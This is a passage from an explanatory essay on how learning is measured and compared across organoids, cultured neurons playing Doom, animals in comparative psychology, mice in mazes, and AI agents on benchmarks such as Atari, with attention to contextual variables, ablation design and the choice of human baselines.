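A third approach lets a program work out which stimuli help. Chao and colleagues developed the idea using simulations in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*. Bakkum and colleagues then applied it to living cultures, according to a later review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*.

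Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used the approach to train organoids on cart-pole in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint published in *Cell Reports* in 2026. An organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of tissue grown from stem cells, and the ones in this study resembled mouse cortex. The researchers placed each organoid on an electrode chip, located up to 32 neurons that they could record and stimulate, and sent 50 pulses to each neuron to see which others responded. They then chose two neurons for input, two for output and a separate group for training signals.

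The input neurons received pulses at rates that depended on the pole's angle θ:

rate = (7 × (0.15 ± sin θ))²

with plus for one neuron and minus for the other. (The preprint prints the 7 outside the square, but only this version gives the rates it states.) Both neurons received about 1.1 pulses a second when the pole was upright. At 16 degrees, where the attempt ended, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. The computer counted the output neurons' spikes over 200 or 300 milliseconds, smoothed the counts slightly, and pushed the cart towards the side of the more active neuron with a force of up to 10 newtons. One extra spike was enough for a push of 8 newtons.

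No training signal arrived while the organoid was balancing the pole. After the pole fell, the computer compared the average time of the last five attempts with that of the last twenty. If the recent average was lower, it stimulated some of the training neurons for 300 milliseconds. Under "random" training it picked five of them by chance. Under "adaptive" training it picked a pair, using a simple reinforcement learning program that keeps a value V for each candidate:

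V ← V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E

R is how long the pole stayed up. E records how recently the program used that candidate. It rises by 1 with each use and shrinks to 30% of its value at each step. If the program picks a candidate with a value of 20 and the pole then stays up for 40 seconds, the candidate's value rises to 26. The program is more likely to pick candidates with higher values next time.

The experiments ran in cycles of 15 minutes of training followed by 45 minutes of rest. A cycle counted as a success if its 90th-percentile time was above 20.5 seconds, a threshold that simulated random controllers exceeded only 1% of the time. To pass, an organoid had to last more than 20.5 seconds in about one attempt in ten. The counts below follow from the preprint's percentages.

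| Training | Successful cycles | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 21 of 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive throughout | 64 of 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the published version, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, gives 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. These figures correspond to the last and second rows of the table, which differ both in how the computer chose the signals and in whether it kept to one kind of training for the whole experiment. The preprint reports no experiments with random training throughout. In the alternating experiments, the figures are 22.8% for adaptive training and 4.4% for random training, still about a fivefold difference.

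Results varied a lot. In one experiment, balancing times rose from about 10 seconds to over 60, but in an analysis of 32 experiments, only 12 counted as proficient. The outcome depended on which neurons the researchers picked, even within a single organoid. The data that Robbins (2025) released under the same title cover 19 organoids and 432 cycles, an average of about 23 cycles per organoid. Success also tended to cluster in periods of several hours. As with DishBrain's sessions, statistical tests that treat every cycle as independent overstate the evidence.

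UC Santa Cruz reports that performance fell back to baseline after the 45-minute rest. Robbins calls the effect "short-term learning" and describes it as moving an organoid from one state into another. David Haussler, who helped lead the study, suggests that lasting improvement may require organoids with several brain regions.

### How much the coach contributed

The coach program never received the pole's angle and could not act during an attempt, so it was not balancing the pole. Signals from the input neurons had to pass through the tissue to reach the cart. But only the coach received the score, and it had its own learning problem to solve, like a gambler looking for the best slot machine. It tried a stimulus, checked how the next attempts went, and favoured whatever seemed to help. Each stimulus changed the organoid, and the coach determined which changes to encourage.

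The coach may also have held the system's only long-term memory. Robbins and colleagues tracked the values of the coach's stimuli over whole experiments of many cycles, while the organoids lost their gains between cycles. If the coach kept those values during the rests, it could begin each cycle with useful estimates of which stimuli to try. That might partly explain why uninterrupted adaptive training did better.

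Random training is an imperfect control because it stimulated five neurons at a time instead of two. Random pairs would have been a closer match. An even better control would have replayed to one organoid the pairs that the coach had chosen for another. If the replayed pairs had worked just as well, the benefit would have come from a generally useful stimulus and not from the coach responding to each organoid's progress.

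The researchers also contributed through their choice of neurons. They favoured input neurons with strong direct connections to the output neurons, and they chose different neurons if no attempt in the first cycle lasted more than 10 seconds. The strength of these connections before training accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance across experiments.

The strength of the connections matters because balancing a pole takes so little. Near the upright position, the pole's motion follows approximately

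θ″ = aθ − bF

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, F is the force on the cart, and a and b are positive constants that depend on gravity, the masses and the pole's length. Let a controller push with F = kθ + hθ′, where θ′ is how fast the pole is tipping. Then

θ″ = −(bk − a)θ − bhθ′

If k is larger than a/b and h is positive, this is the equation of a damped spring, and the pole settles upright. A linear controller needs only those two weights, or four if it must also keep the cart near the middle of its track. An engineer who knows the constants can calculate the weights without any practice attempts.

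With k alone, the pole would swing back and forth without settling, and any delay in the response would make the swings grow. The organoids' input contained only the angle, so to do well they had to infer the speed of tipping from the lingering effects of earlier pulses. Robbins and colleagues report that a well-trained organoid's responses reflected both the angle and the speed. But an input neuron that excites the correct output neuron supplies a rough version of k. The researchers selected for this kind of connection before training, so the organoids began with a useful prior.

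The standard version of the task is capped at 500 steps, and the program in *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* reached that cap. The organoids' threshold of 20.5 seconds is about 68 steps of 300 milliseconds, in a version with no limit on how far the cart could roll. The steps may cover different amounts of simulated time, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but 68 steps is far from mastery.

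### Doom on living neurons

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game, on the CL1, a computer containing living cells that the company sells. The neurons died often in the game, and a company scientist compared them to a beginner. Sean Cole, an independent developer, wrote the software and published it. In Cole's *doom-neuron*, the code repository, the system works as a loop:

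1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls. It chooses the pattern of electrical pulses for the cells.
2. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes that follow.
3. A decoder multiplies the spike counts by a set of weights to choose the player's movements and shots.
4. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Pong comparison, uses the game's reward to adjust the encoder and the decoder. The cells receive pulses that depend on the same reward, and the pulses can be stronger when the outcome was unexpected.

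The encoder, the cells and the decoder can all change during training. PPO cannot calculate how a small change in a pulse would alter the spikes, so it treats the choice of pulses as the action and raises the probability of choices that led to reward. It treats the cells as part of the game, so training can improve play even if the cells learn nothing.

Cole offers two pieces of evidence that the cells learned. The reward still went up when he froze the encoder, and there was no learning when he replaced the spikes with random numbers or zeros (an ablation). The repository's documentation gives no figures for either result.

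The ablations show that information about the game was passing through the cells, but not that the cells learned, because a bundle of wires in their place would have produced the same results. In the version used for the video, the decoder computes a weighted sum of the spike counts and adds no constant. If every count is zero, the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so the system could not have learned to play even if the cells had only been passing signals along. Random numbers cut the link between the screen and the player's actions, and without that link no software could learn a good policy.

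Freezing the encoder is a better test, but Cole does not say that he also froze the decoder, which trains by default. The rise in reward could have come from the decoder learning to make better use of spikes from unchanging cells.

Cole's documentation also warns that an optional, more complex decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", which means that it starts to play the game itself. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) presented this as a problem with the demonstration, but the video used a different decoder. Cole adds that random spikes from the development software may have caused the effect. For the same reason, he says that the safeguard of leaving out the constant, which helped in testing, needs checking on real cells.

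Buntz also reports that "the game still plays" when a user ablates the signal, which can be consistent with Cole's report of zero learning. The code replaces the spike counts before they reach the decoder, so the program keeps running and the player keeps moving without necessarily improving.

For *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026), published four days later, Buntz ran the software without any cells. On the main machine, 27% of episodes passed a modest score with the signal intact, compared with 7% when it was replaced by random numbers and 8% when it was replaced by zeros. He concluded that the structured signal mattered, but said that only a test with live neurons could show whether they were learning.

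Even the narrower conclusion is doubtful. Cortical Labs' *Simulator-Only Components*, part of the documentation for its development software, lists two built-in sources of simulated spikes, a random generator, which is the default, and a replay of an old recording. Neither depends on what is happening in the game. Unless Buntz wrote his own source, his "intact" signal contained no information about *Doom* either. The gap would then have to come from something else, such as the different range of the numbers or luck. Buntz ran only ten episodes per condition for each random starting point, and found that the results depended heavily on the starting point.

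### Tests that divide the credit

The most useful missing comparison is between the hybrid and PPO controlling the player directly. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the hybrid beat the algorithm running alone, but gives no scores or details of the test. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* found no sign that anyone had run this comparison and suggests that the algorithm would probably do better without the cells. The repository's documentation contains no such result. The test reported in Scientific American may have been one of the ablations, in which case the algorithm was playing with its controls disconnected.

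For a hybrid of software and tissue, these tests would show much more than the ones Cole describes:

| Test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder and the decoder, and keep giving the cells feedback | Any lasting improvement comes from the cells |
| Do the same, but deliver the feedback at unrelated times | Whether the cells respond to reward or just to stimulation |
| Replace the cells with a fixed filter that copies their average responses before training | How much the software can learn through a channel that never changes |
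| Connect the software directly to the controls | Whether the cells help at all |

Replacing the tissue with noise is still a useful check for leaks. If the system learns anyway, information is reaching the controls by a route that bypasses the cells. Some apparent learning may not need neurons. Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment in which an electrically active gel with no cells improved at a version of Pong.

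Freezing one part at a time may not separate the two parts' contributions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the score rises by 40 points when both the software and the cells can learn, by 10 when only the software can, and by 5 when only the cells can. Freezing the cells reduces the gain by 30 points and freezing the software reduces it by 35, which adds up to more than the whole gain. Most of the improvement came from the two adapting to each other, so no single percentage describes the cells' contribution. Researchers would have to report the results for all the combinations.

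Cortical Labs claims on its website that its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". Testing the data claim on *Doom* would require comparing the hybrid's learning curve with that of PPO connected directly to the controls, with both plotted against game steps. The hybrid's count would have to include every step used to train the encoder and decoder. By default, PPO collects 2,048 steps before each update, or about three and a half minutes of play at ten steps a second, and then trains on them four times.

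## How the way a task is posed changes measured learning

In the Pong comparison, the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle and the algorithms did not, so the algorithms' low scores are poor evidence of how well they learn. Psychologists who compare animal species have faced this problem for more than a century. An animal may fail a test because it can't learn the task, but also because it is too well fed to care about the reward, can't see the stimulus or can't work the lever. Psychologists use the term "contextual variables" for factors like these, which can make equally able learners perform differently.

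The American psychologist Edward Thorndike began laboratory comparisons of learning in the 1890s by giving similar problems to fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) reports that his monkeys seemed to learn more than his cats, and faster, but that the pattern of learning looked much the same in every animal. Thorndike suggested that the underlying processes might be the same too. Most psychologists came to agree, and then studied learning in a few convenient species.

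### Varying what nobody can equalise

Bitterman thought Thorndike's conclusion needed more testing, and he found differences between species. Rats that had run a maze for bran mash made more errors when the reward changed to sunflower seeds than rats that had always received seeds. Goldfish that had struck a target for 40 worms kept striking just as promptly when the reward fell to four, although fish that had always received four were slower. Perhaps rats anticipate a particular reward and react when it doesn't arrive, while goldfish only form habits.

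That conclusion requires the two tests to be equivalent, and Bitterman saw no way to ensure that they were. Nobody can make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or work out how many worms a goldfish values as much as a rat values a food pellet. He proposed instead to vary each condition within a species and see whether the result changed.

One of his examples concerns how long animals keep responding after rewards stop. Rats rewarded on a random half of their training trials usually persist longer than rats rewarded on every trial. In African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, those rewarded on every trial persisted longer instead. The researchers got the same result with moderately hungry fish and much hungrier ones, so a difference in hunger is unlikely to explain why the fish and the rats behaved differently. To test whether effort, the attractiveness of the reward or the demands on the senses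 explain it, researchers would have to vary each of them in the same way.

The method can require thousands of animals. Five contextual variables with three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so testing ten animals per combination would take 2,430 animals of each species. Bitterman accepted that researchers would usually have to sample the combinations, and warned that the sample might be too small.

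Macphail (1987) explains in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that earlier investigators had counted the trials or errors an animal needed to master a task. Bitterman instead asked whether the same variables affected performance in the same way in each species. Trials to mastery is a measure of sample efficiency, so he set aside the kind of score people now use to compare brains with machines.

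### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had shown a difference in intelligence between any two nonhuman species. He therefore recommended accepting the null hypothesis that these species don't differ in the kinds of learning they can do or in how well they learn. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to an inborn capacity for language.

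In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), Macphail considered two other explanations for the lack of clear differences between species and found neither convincing. One was that psychologists had exaggerated the importance of contextual variables. The other was that each species has learning mechanisms so specialised for its way of life that comparing them makes no sense.

He counted only failure as evidence of a difference between species, and only after researchers had varied the conditions systematically. A chimpanzee's success at a task can't show that chimpanzees are cleverer than pigeons if nobody has given pigeons a suitable version of it.

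Some apparent differences disappeared on closer study. Rats switched from a strong sugar solution to a weak one showed the disappointment effect in their drinking but not in their running down a runway. Bitterman himself later found that goldfish could associate a colour with the orientation of a line, which they could not have done if they only formed habits.

Another example comes from the radial maze, where an animal collects food from several arms and wastes effort if it revisits one. In 1981, researchers found that pigeons did much worse than rats in this maze, and they attributed the difference to the birds' spatial memory. Macphail suspected that the test was responsible. In 1985, another team made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the 1981 study.

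Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a task for which researchers identified the contextual variables one at a time. A bird sees a sample picture and two others, and gets food if it pecks the one that matches the sample. After training the bird on some pictures, the researchers switch to new ones. A bird that has learned to match should do well immediately, while one that has memorised the right response to each display should have to start again.

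Early studies found little sign that pigeons learned to match pictures to a sample. A researcher then varied how many times the birds had to peck the sample before the other pictures appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new pictures, but birds that pecked it 20 times did as well with new pictures as with the old ones. When a second team's pigeons failed despite making 20 pecks, the researchers noticed that they had trained the birds with two pictures instead of three. Two pictures make only four possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, but three make twelve (three samples, two wrong answers and two sides), so learning the rule becomes easier than memorising. With 20 pecks and three pictures, pigeons did as well as monkeys in a similar experiment, and failed with the same kinds of new pictures.

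Most of the published commentaries on Macphail's 1987 article were negative. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), two commentators called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Others have since challenged it with evidence. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) argues from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence, and that some of their clever behaviour involves more than learning associations. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, an article on jumping spiders, points out that primates, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature decides the answer and selective attention can therefore help.

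A deeper objection is that the hypothesis may be impossible to prove false. Macphail conceded that no finite list of contextual variables exists, so his supporters can always propose another. Zentall (2021) raises this objection in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, despite being sympathetic to the hypothesis.

Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that vertebrates don't differ in the kinds of things they can learn, but they think species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions. In the matching experiments, monkeys needed one response to the sample and two training pictures, while pigeons needed 20 responses and three pictures. Researchers can measure that difference without knowing whether the list of contextual variables is complete.

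### Apes, children and upbringing

Comparisons between apes and children are also difficult because the two groups usually differ in much more than species. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) criticised two decades of claims that humans have greater social intelligence than apes. The studies behind these claims compared people from industrialised Western societies with captive apes that had little experience of the same style of social interaction. The groups could also differ in age and testing conditions. The paper's title comes from Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, which criticised comparisons of intelligence between human groups that had been unequally prepared for the tests.

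A two-group study can't separate species from upbringing if all the children were raised one way and all the apes another. As a made-up example, if children average 80 points on a test of understanding gestures, apes raised in an institution average 40 and apes raised among people average 65, then 25 points of the 40-point gap are associated with the apes' upbringing. The remaining 15 could reflect species, age or the way the researchers ran the test. A complete design would need a fourth group, children raised as captive apes are, which no one could ethically create.

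*The lemur baseline*, a study using a standard set of tests for primates, shows how such problems arise in practice. In one task, the animals had to learn how to use a tube by watching a human. Lemurs, baboons and long-tailed macaques all failed, while great apes had done better. Yet wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones, which suggests that they can learn from one another. The paper suggests that a human demonstrator may have given apes an advantage because they are more closely related to humans, and that animals with less nimble hands may have been unable to shake the tube or push a stick into it. Lemurs also did better than apes on the tasks meant to measure understanding of other minds, which would be surprising if those tasks measured it well.

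Tomasello's (2022) review, *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, bears on the dispute, though it is not a direct reply to Leavens and colleagues. Tomasello reports that over 25 years, research went from a few conflicting findings to showing that great apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, and use this understanding when they compete. This change supports the critics' warning against treating a failed test as evidence of a missing ability. It also gives defenders of ape research a reasonable answer, that the tests have been good enough to reveal abilities as well as failures. Neither point settles how much of any remaining gap between apes and children is due to species.

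### A mouse in a labyrinth

How a task is posed can change measured learning speed by a factor of thousands, even within one species. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes mice that spent a night exploring a dark labyrinth with 63 forks and 64 dead ends. For ten mildly thirsty mice, one dead end held a water port that gave a drop when a mouse poked it and then shut off for 90 seconds.

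All ten mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. The direct route from the entrance required six correct decisions in a row, with three options at each junction (including turning back). After about ten rewards, the mice could reach the water port efficiently, and by late in the night about three-quarters of their trips there were perfect. When the researchers rotated the maze by 180 degrees, three of the four mice they tested still went straight to the correct place, so they weren't simply following scent marks or other cues on the maze.

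To compare this with other tasks, Rosenberg and colleagues measured the information that each task requires, in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among three takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the whole route takes

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits

Ten rewards for 9.5 bits is roughly one bit per reward. The researchers contrasted this with a standard laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small steering wheel according to which side of a screen a stimulus appears on. They counted this task as one bit. Mice need about 10,000 attempts before they stop improving, and even then they make many mistakes.

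| Divided by | Labyrinth | Steering wheel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 9.5 bits in 10 | 1 bit in 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Time | about 10 bits an hour | less than 1 bit a month | about 6,000 |
| Decisions | 9.5 bits in up to 2,000 | 1 bit in 10,000 | at least 50 |

The paper's abstract rounds the advantage down to 1,000-fold, and its discussion gives the figures behind the first two rows. The third row follows from the paper's estimate that mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour in the labyrinth and learned the route within an hour. The advantage is much smaller per decision because the mice made many unrewarded choices while earning their ten rewards.

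Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a similar maze in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their computer models suggest that mice do much of their learning while exploring, before the first reward, so counting only rewards leaves this experience out. They also tested mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, brain regions that scientists often consider essential for rapid learning. These mice learned the maze too, but more slowly, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

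The figure of 9.5 bits also assumes perfect learning. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, gives formulas for learners that still make mistakes. When an animal has to match two stimuli with two responses and is right with probability p, it has learned

L = 2 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

out of a possible two. A mouse that is right 85% of the time has learned about 0.78 bits, or 0.00008 bits per attempt if it took 10,000 attempts. A similar correction to the labyrinth result makes little difference. If half the trips were perfect after ten rewards, and mistakes were equally likely at every junction, the mice had learned about 5.9 bits instead of 9.5. Their rate per reward would still be thousands of times higher than the rate per attempt at the steering wheel.

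Meister's survey found this range in other species too. A rat can learn to fear a sound after hearing it once with an electric shock, which is one bit from one experience. A child may learn a new animal's name after hearing it a few times, which is worth 4.7 bits in a picture book with 26 animals. Meister puts a professional golfer's accuracy at 11 bits or more after about five years of hitting 100 balls a day. Eleven bits would be about 0.00006 bits per shot, slightly slower than the mouse at the steering wheel. Neither a mouse nor a human therefore has a single learning rate, and choosing a different task could change the result of comparing an AI system with "a mouse" by a factor of 10,000.

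Meister suggests that mice learn the laboratory tasks slowly because they find the rules implausible. Nothing in a mouse's natural life connects a pattern on a screen with a wheel and a drop of juice. If a mouse considers such a rule 1,000 times less plausible than an ordinary one, it should demand 1,000 times stronger evidence.

That can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier button example, each press doubled the odds on the true rule, so ten extra presses would make up for a thousandfold handicap. If a mouse needed 5,000 extra rewards to overcome the same handicap, each reward would raise the odds by only about 0.14%. The mouse must therefore be getting very little evidence from each reward, or making poor use of it.

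Meister offers two possible reasons for this. Coincidences, such as an itch just before a reward, may keep distracting the animal from the true rule. Or its brain may first have to develop neurons that respond specifically to the new stimuli, which is slow. The second idea can be tested, because it predicts that a mouse would learn faster if it had first spent weeks with the same stimuli and actions but without the rule linking them to rewards.

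Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some errors may reflect exploration rather than a failure to learn. In the labyrinth, mice kept exploring long after they knew the way to the water. In a box with two possible responses, an animal can explore only by giving the wrong answer.

Human teachers can avoid much of this trouble by explaining the task. Meister notes that people can start playing a card game decently within minutes of hearing the rules, while monkeys would need months to learn them. An experimenter who explains the task to only one of two learners gives that learner a large advantage.

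### Performance and competence in machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies a similar caution to AI by distinguishing competence, which is what a system is capable of, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A system can perform badly because it lacks an ability or because something about the test prevents it from using an ability it has.

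Some image classifiers confidently label patterns that look to people like television static as objects, such as a robin. A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels, which has no option for static that looks slightly like a robin. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similarly restricted choice, people picked the classifier's label more often than chance. Part of the difference between people and machines therefore came from the answers available to them.

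But this remedy takes away the option people would normally use, which is to say that a picture of static is just static. When people agree with a machine about the best of several bad labels, that doesn't show that the machine can recognise static as they can. If the classifier has to work without supervision, its inability to reject a picture is a real weakness.

High scores need the same scrutiny as low ones. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses the argument of psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that there is remarkably weak evidence that neural networks recognise objects as people do. They want severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Matching human accuracy is not a severe test of whether networks recognise objects as people do, because a network could reach the same accuracy by a very different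 method.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other systems against an inflated idea of what humans can do. One complaint he examines is that neural networks need far more training examples than people do.

A child might learn what a giraffe looks like from a single toy. If she plays with it for ten minutes and shifts her gaze three times a second, she gets 1,800 views of it. A researcher who counts each of a network's training images as a sample should at least consider counting each of the child's views too. But 1,800 views of one toy vary much less than 1,800 photographs of different giraffes, so counting views may narrow the measured gap between child and network without showing that a network could learn from what the child saw. The direct test would be to train a network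 on the same views and see how well it recognised other giraffes.

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, re-examined a comparison in which people had received more help than language models. The original study had found that the models were worse than people at sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The dogs that the farmer near the fences feeds bark." To choose the right verb forms, a reader has to connect "feeds" with "farmer" and "bark" with "dogs". The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had been given only the sentences. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, which was much less material than the people's training. The models then did better than the people had, and could also handle more deeply nested sentences. His reanalysis of the human results suggested that people may have started out no better than chance on the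 hardest sentences.

Equal instructions don't make the learners equal in other ways. A large language model has already read far more text than any person. Researchers who try many prompts may also find one that works by luck. A model that guesses on ten questions with two possible answers each has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. With 20 prompts and independent guesses each time, the chance that at least one prompt produces such a score is about 68%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the prompt with one set of questions and testing the model on another.

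*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers can underestimate a language model by holding it to human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking a feature of the test that prevents a competent model from performing well. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's method because people use a different one. For instance, if a network adds hours on a clock face by combining rotations instead of counting, and it gets new sums right, its unusual method is a poor reason to deny that it can add.

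Grammar tests show how auxiliary oversight can happen. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Answering the question takes the ability to interpret the request as well as knowledge of grammar. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a recent review, Hu and Frank showed that these extra demands can hide what a model is capable of. But comparing probabilities has problems too, because a sentence may get a higher probability for its familiar words rather than its grammar.

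### When an excuse can be tested

Millière and Rathkopf's approach faces the objection that Zentall raised about Macphail's. Someone defending a model can blame any failure on the prompt, the answer format or some extra demand that nobody has thought of yet. If every failure can be excused this way, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

Bitterman's method provides part of the answer. Someone who blames a contextual variable should name it and predict what will happen when it changes. In the matching experiments, the proposed explanation was that pigeons memorised the displays, which implied that more pecks and more pictures would help. If the birds had still failed, the explanation would have been much less convincing. Likewise, a critic who says that a language model misunderstood the instructions should be able to raise its score on new questions by writing clearer instructions.

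The experimenter also has to make sure that the change removes an obstacle without supplying the answer. A prompt that works through a nested sentence step by step might teach the model a new method. One check is to give the same prompt to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the prompt may be supplying the method. The improvement would still be useful to someone who wanted the task done, but it would be weak evidence that the first model already had the ability.

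Researchers can't prove that a learner lacks an ability by ruling out other explanations for its failure, because an untested variable might still matter. But each explanation they rule out makes it less plausible that the task setup is to blame, and they can also report how much help each learner needed. If one model needs eight examples to handle nested sentences and another needs none, that difference is a result in its own right, whatever either model might do under untested conditions.

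## Atari games and the human baseline

The best-known benchmark for comparing people with learning algorithms uses video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2015, researchers at the AI company DeepMind reported that DQN had learned to play 49 of these games from the screen image and the score. They used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. On 29 games, DQN scored at least 75% of the way from random play to a professional games tester's score, which the researchers counted as human-level play.

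The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. Tester and agent used the same emulator, without sound, and the tester could not pause the game or reload a saved one. But a group of cognitive scientists replied that DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, which was nearly 500 times as much practice as the tester had.

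Their main example was *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After all 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. A later version reached 83%, but it was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Random play earns about 1.5%. Two of the critics then tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on video, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points within 20 minutes of practice, compared with the tester's average of 4,335.

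*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) reports learning curves from 127 people recruited online, each playing one of four games that was new to them. The researchers chose two games in which people beat a later version of DQN and two in which they didn't. Players knew only which keys to use when they started, and had to work out the rest as they played for at least 15 minutes. They did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes, and in all four they took a few minutes to pass the level the agent had reached after 115 hours.

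These curves somewhat overstate the players' skill, because each point shows a person's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average. A fairly good game of *Frostbite* lasted about a minute and a half, so a player could fit ten into a 15-minute session. If a player's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten games will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above that player's average, even without any learning. The two critics' *Frostbite* scores have the same bias. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in *Frostbite* and *Venture* people also passed the level the agent had reached after 920 hours.

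Tsividis and colleagues concede that the comparison with the agent's early scores is unfair, because people can already see and the agent has to learn to. People also recognise many of the objects on the screen, and experimenters have tried to remove this knowledge by disguising the objects.

### One game, three scores

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

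score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Random play gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. For example, *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a learning algorithm of that name, lists an average of 2,222 points in the helicopter game *Chopper Command* for DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside a learned model of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the usual reference scores as 811 for random play and 7,387.8 for the human:

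(2,222 − 811) ÷ (7,387.8 − 811) = 1,411 ÷ 6,576.8 ≈ 21.5%

Using the world record as the human baseline gives a very different result. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* lists the record for *Chopper Command* as 999,900. Against that baseline, DreamerV3 scores 0.14% and the professional tester scores 0.66%.

Even the tester's score in *Chopper Command* differs between two papers that both trace their human scores to the 2015 DQN study. One of them, *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2020), lists 9,882 for the human and 671 for random play.

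| Reference | Random | Human | DreamerV3's 2,222 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Weak World Models* | 811 | 7,387.8 | 21.5% |
| Kielak | 671 | 9,882 | 16.8% |
| Top of the score range | 811 | 999,900 | 0.14% |

The choice matters much more in *Boxing*. DreamerV3 scores 82, the human scores 12.1 in one table and 4.3 in the other, and random play scores close to zero in both. The agent's normalised score is therefore either 683% or 2,043%, and this difference alone changes an average over 26 games by 52 percentage points. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) takes its human scores from a 2016 paper instead, so researchers who normalise by "the human score" need to report which one they used.

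### Disputes about the baseline

The original study averaged the scores from one professional's episodes, but later papers often describe this baseline as more representative. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) says that its agent outperformed "the average human". *DyMoDreamer* (2025) says that "the human players" familiarised themselves with each game under the same constraints as the agent.

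One professional tester with two hours of practice is also far from the best that people can do. In 2019 Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued that the usual baseline underestimates human ability, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. They proposed dividing agents' scores by the world record instead, and capping each game at 200%. The review gives Agent57, a 2020 agent, an average of 126% on the world-record scale without the cap. But *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that with the cap, the best agent, LBC, averages only 77%, although it averages more than 11,000% on the tester's scale.

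A made-up example shows how both results can be true. An agent that scores 50% of the record in each of four games and 425% in a fifth averages 125%, but only 80% if each game's score is capped at 200%. A reader who saw only the uncapped average could conclude that the agent generally beats record holders, when it does so in one game out of five.

World records are a sensible standard for calling an agent superhuman but a poor one for measuring learning speed. A record is the best game by anyone who has tried for it, and nobody measured how much that player had practiced. The tester who practiced for two hours is a weaker player, but we know how much practice they had at the game.

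Time limits can distort the comparison too. The tester's episodes ended after five minutes at most (though Tsividis and colleagues describe them as lasting over five minutes). In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), agents can play for up to 30 minutes. Suppose two players each earn 100 points a minute and never lose, and random play earns nothing. One stops after five minutes with 500 points, and the other stops after 30 with 3,000. If the first player is the baseline, the second gets a human-normalised score of 600%, even though they play equally well.

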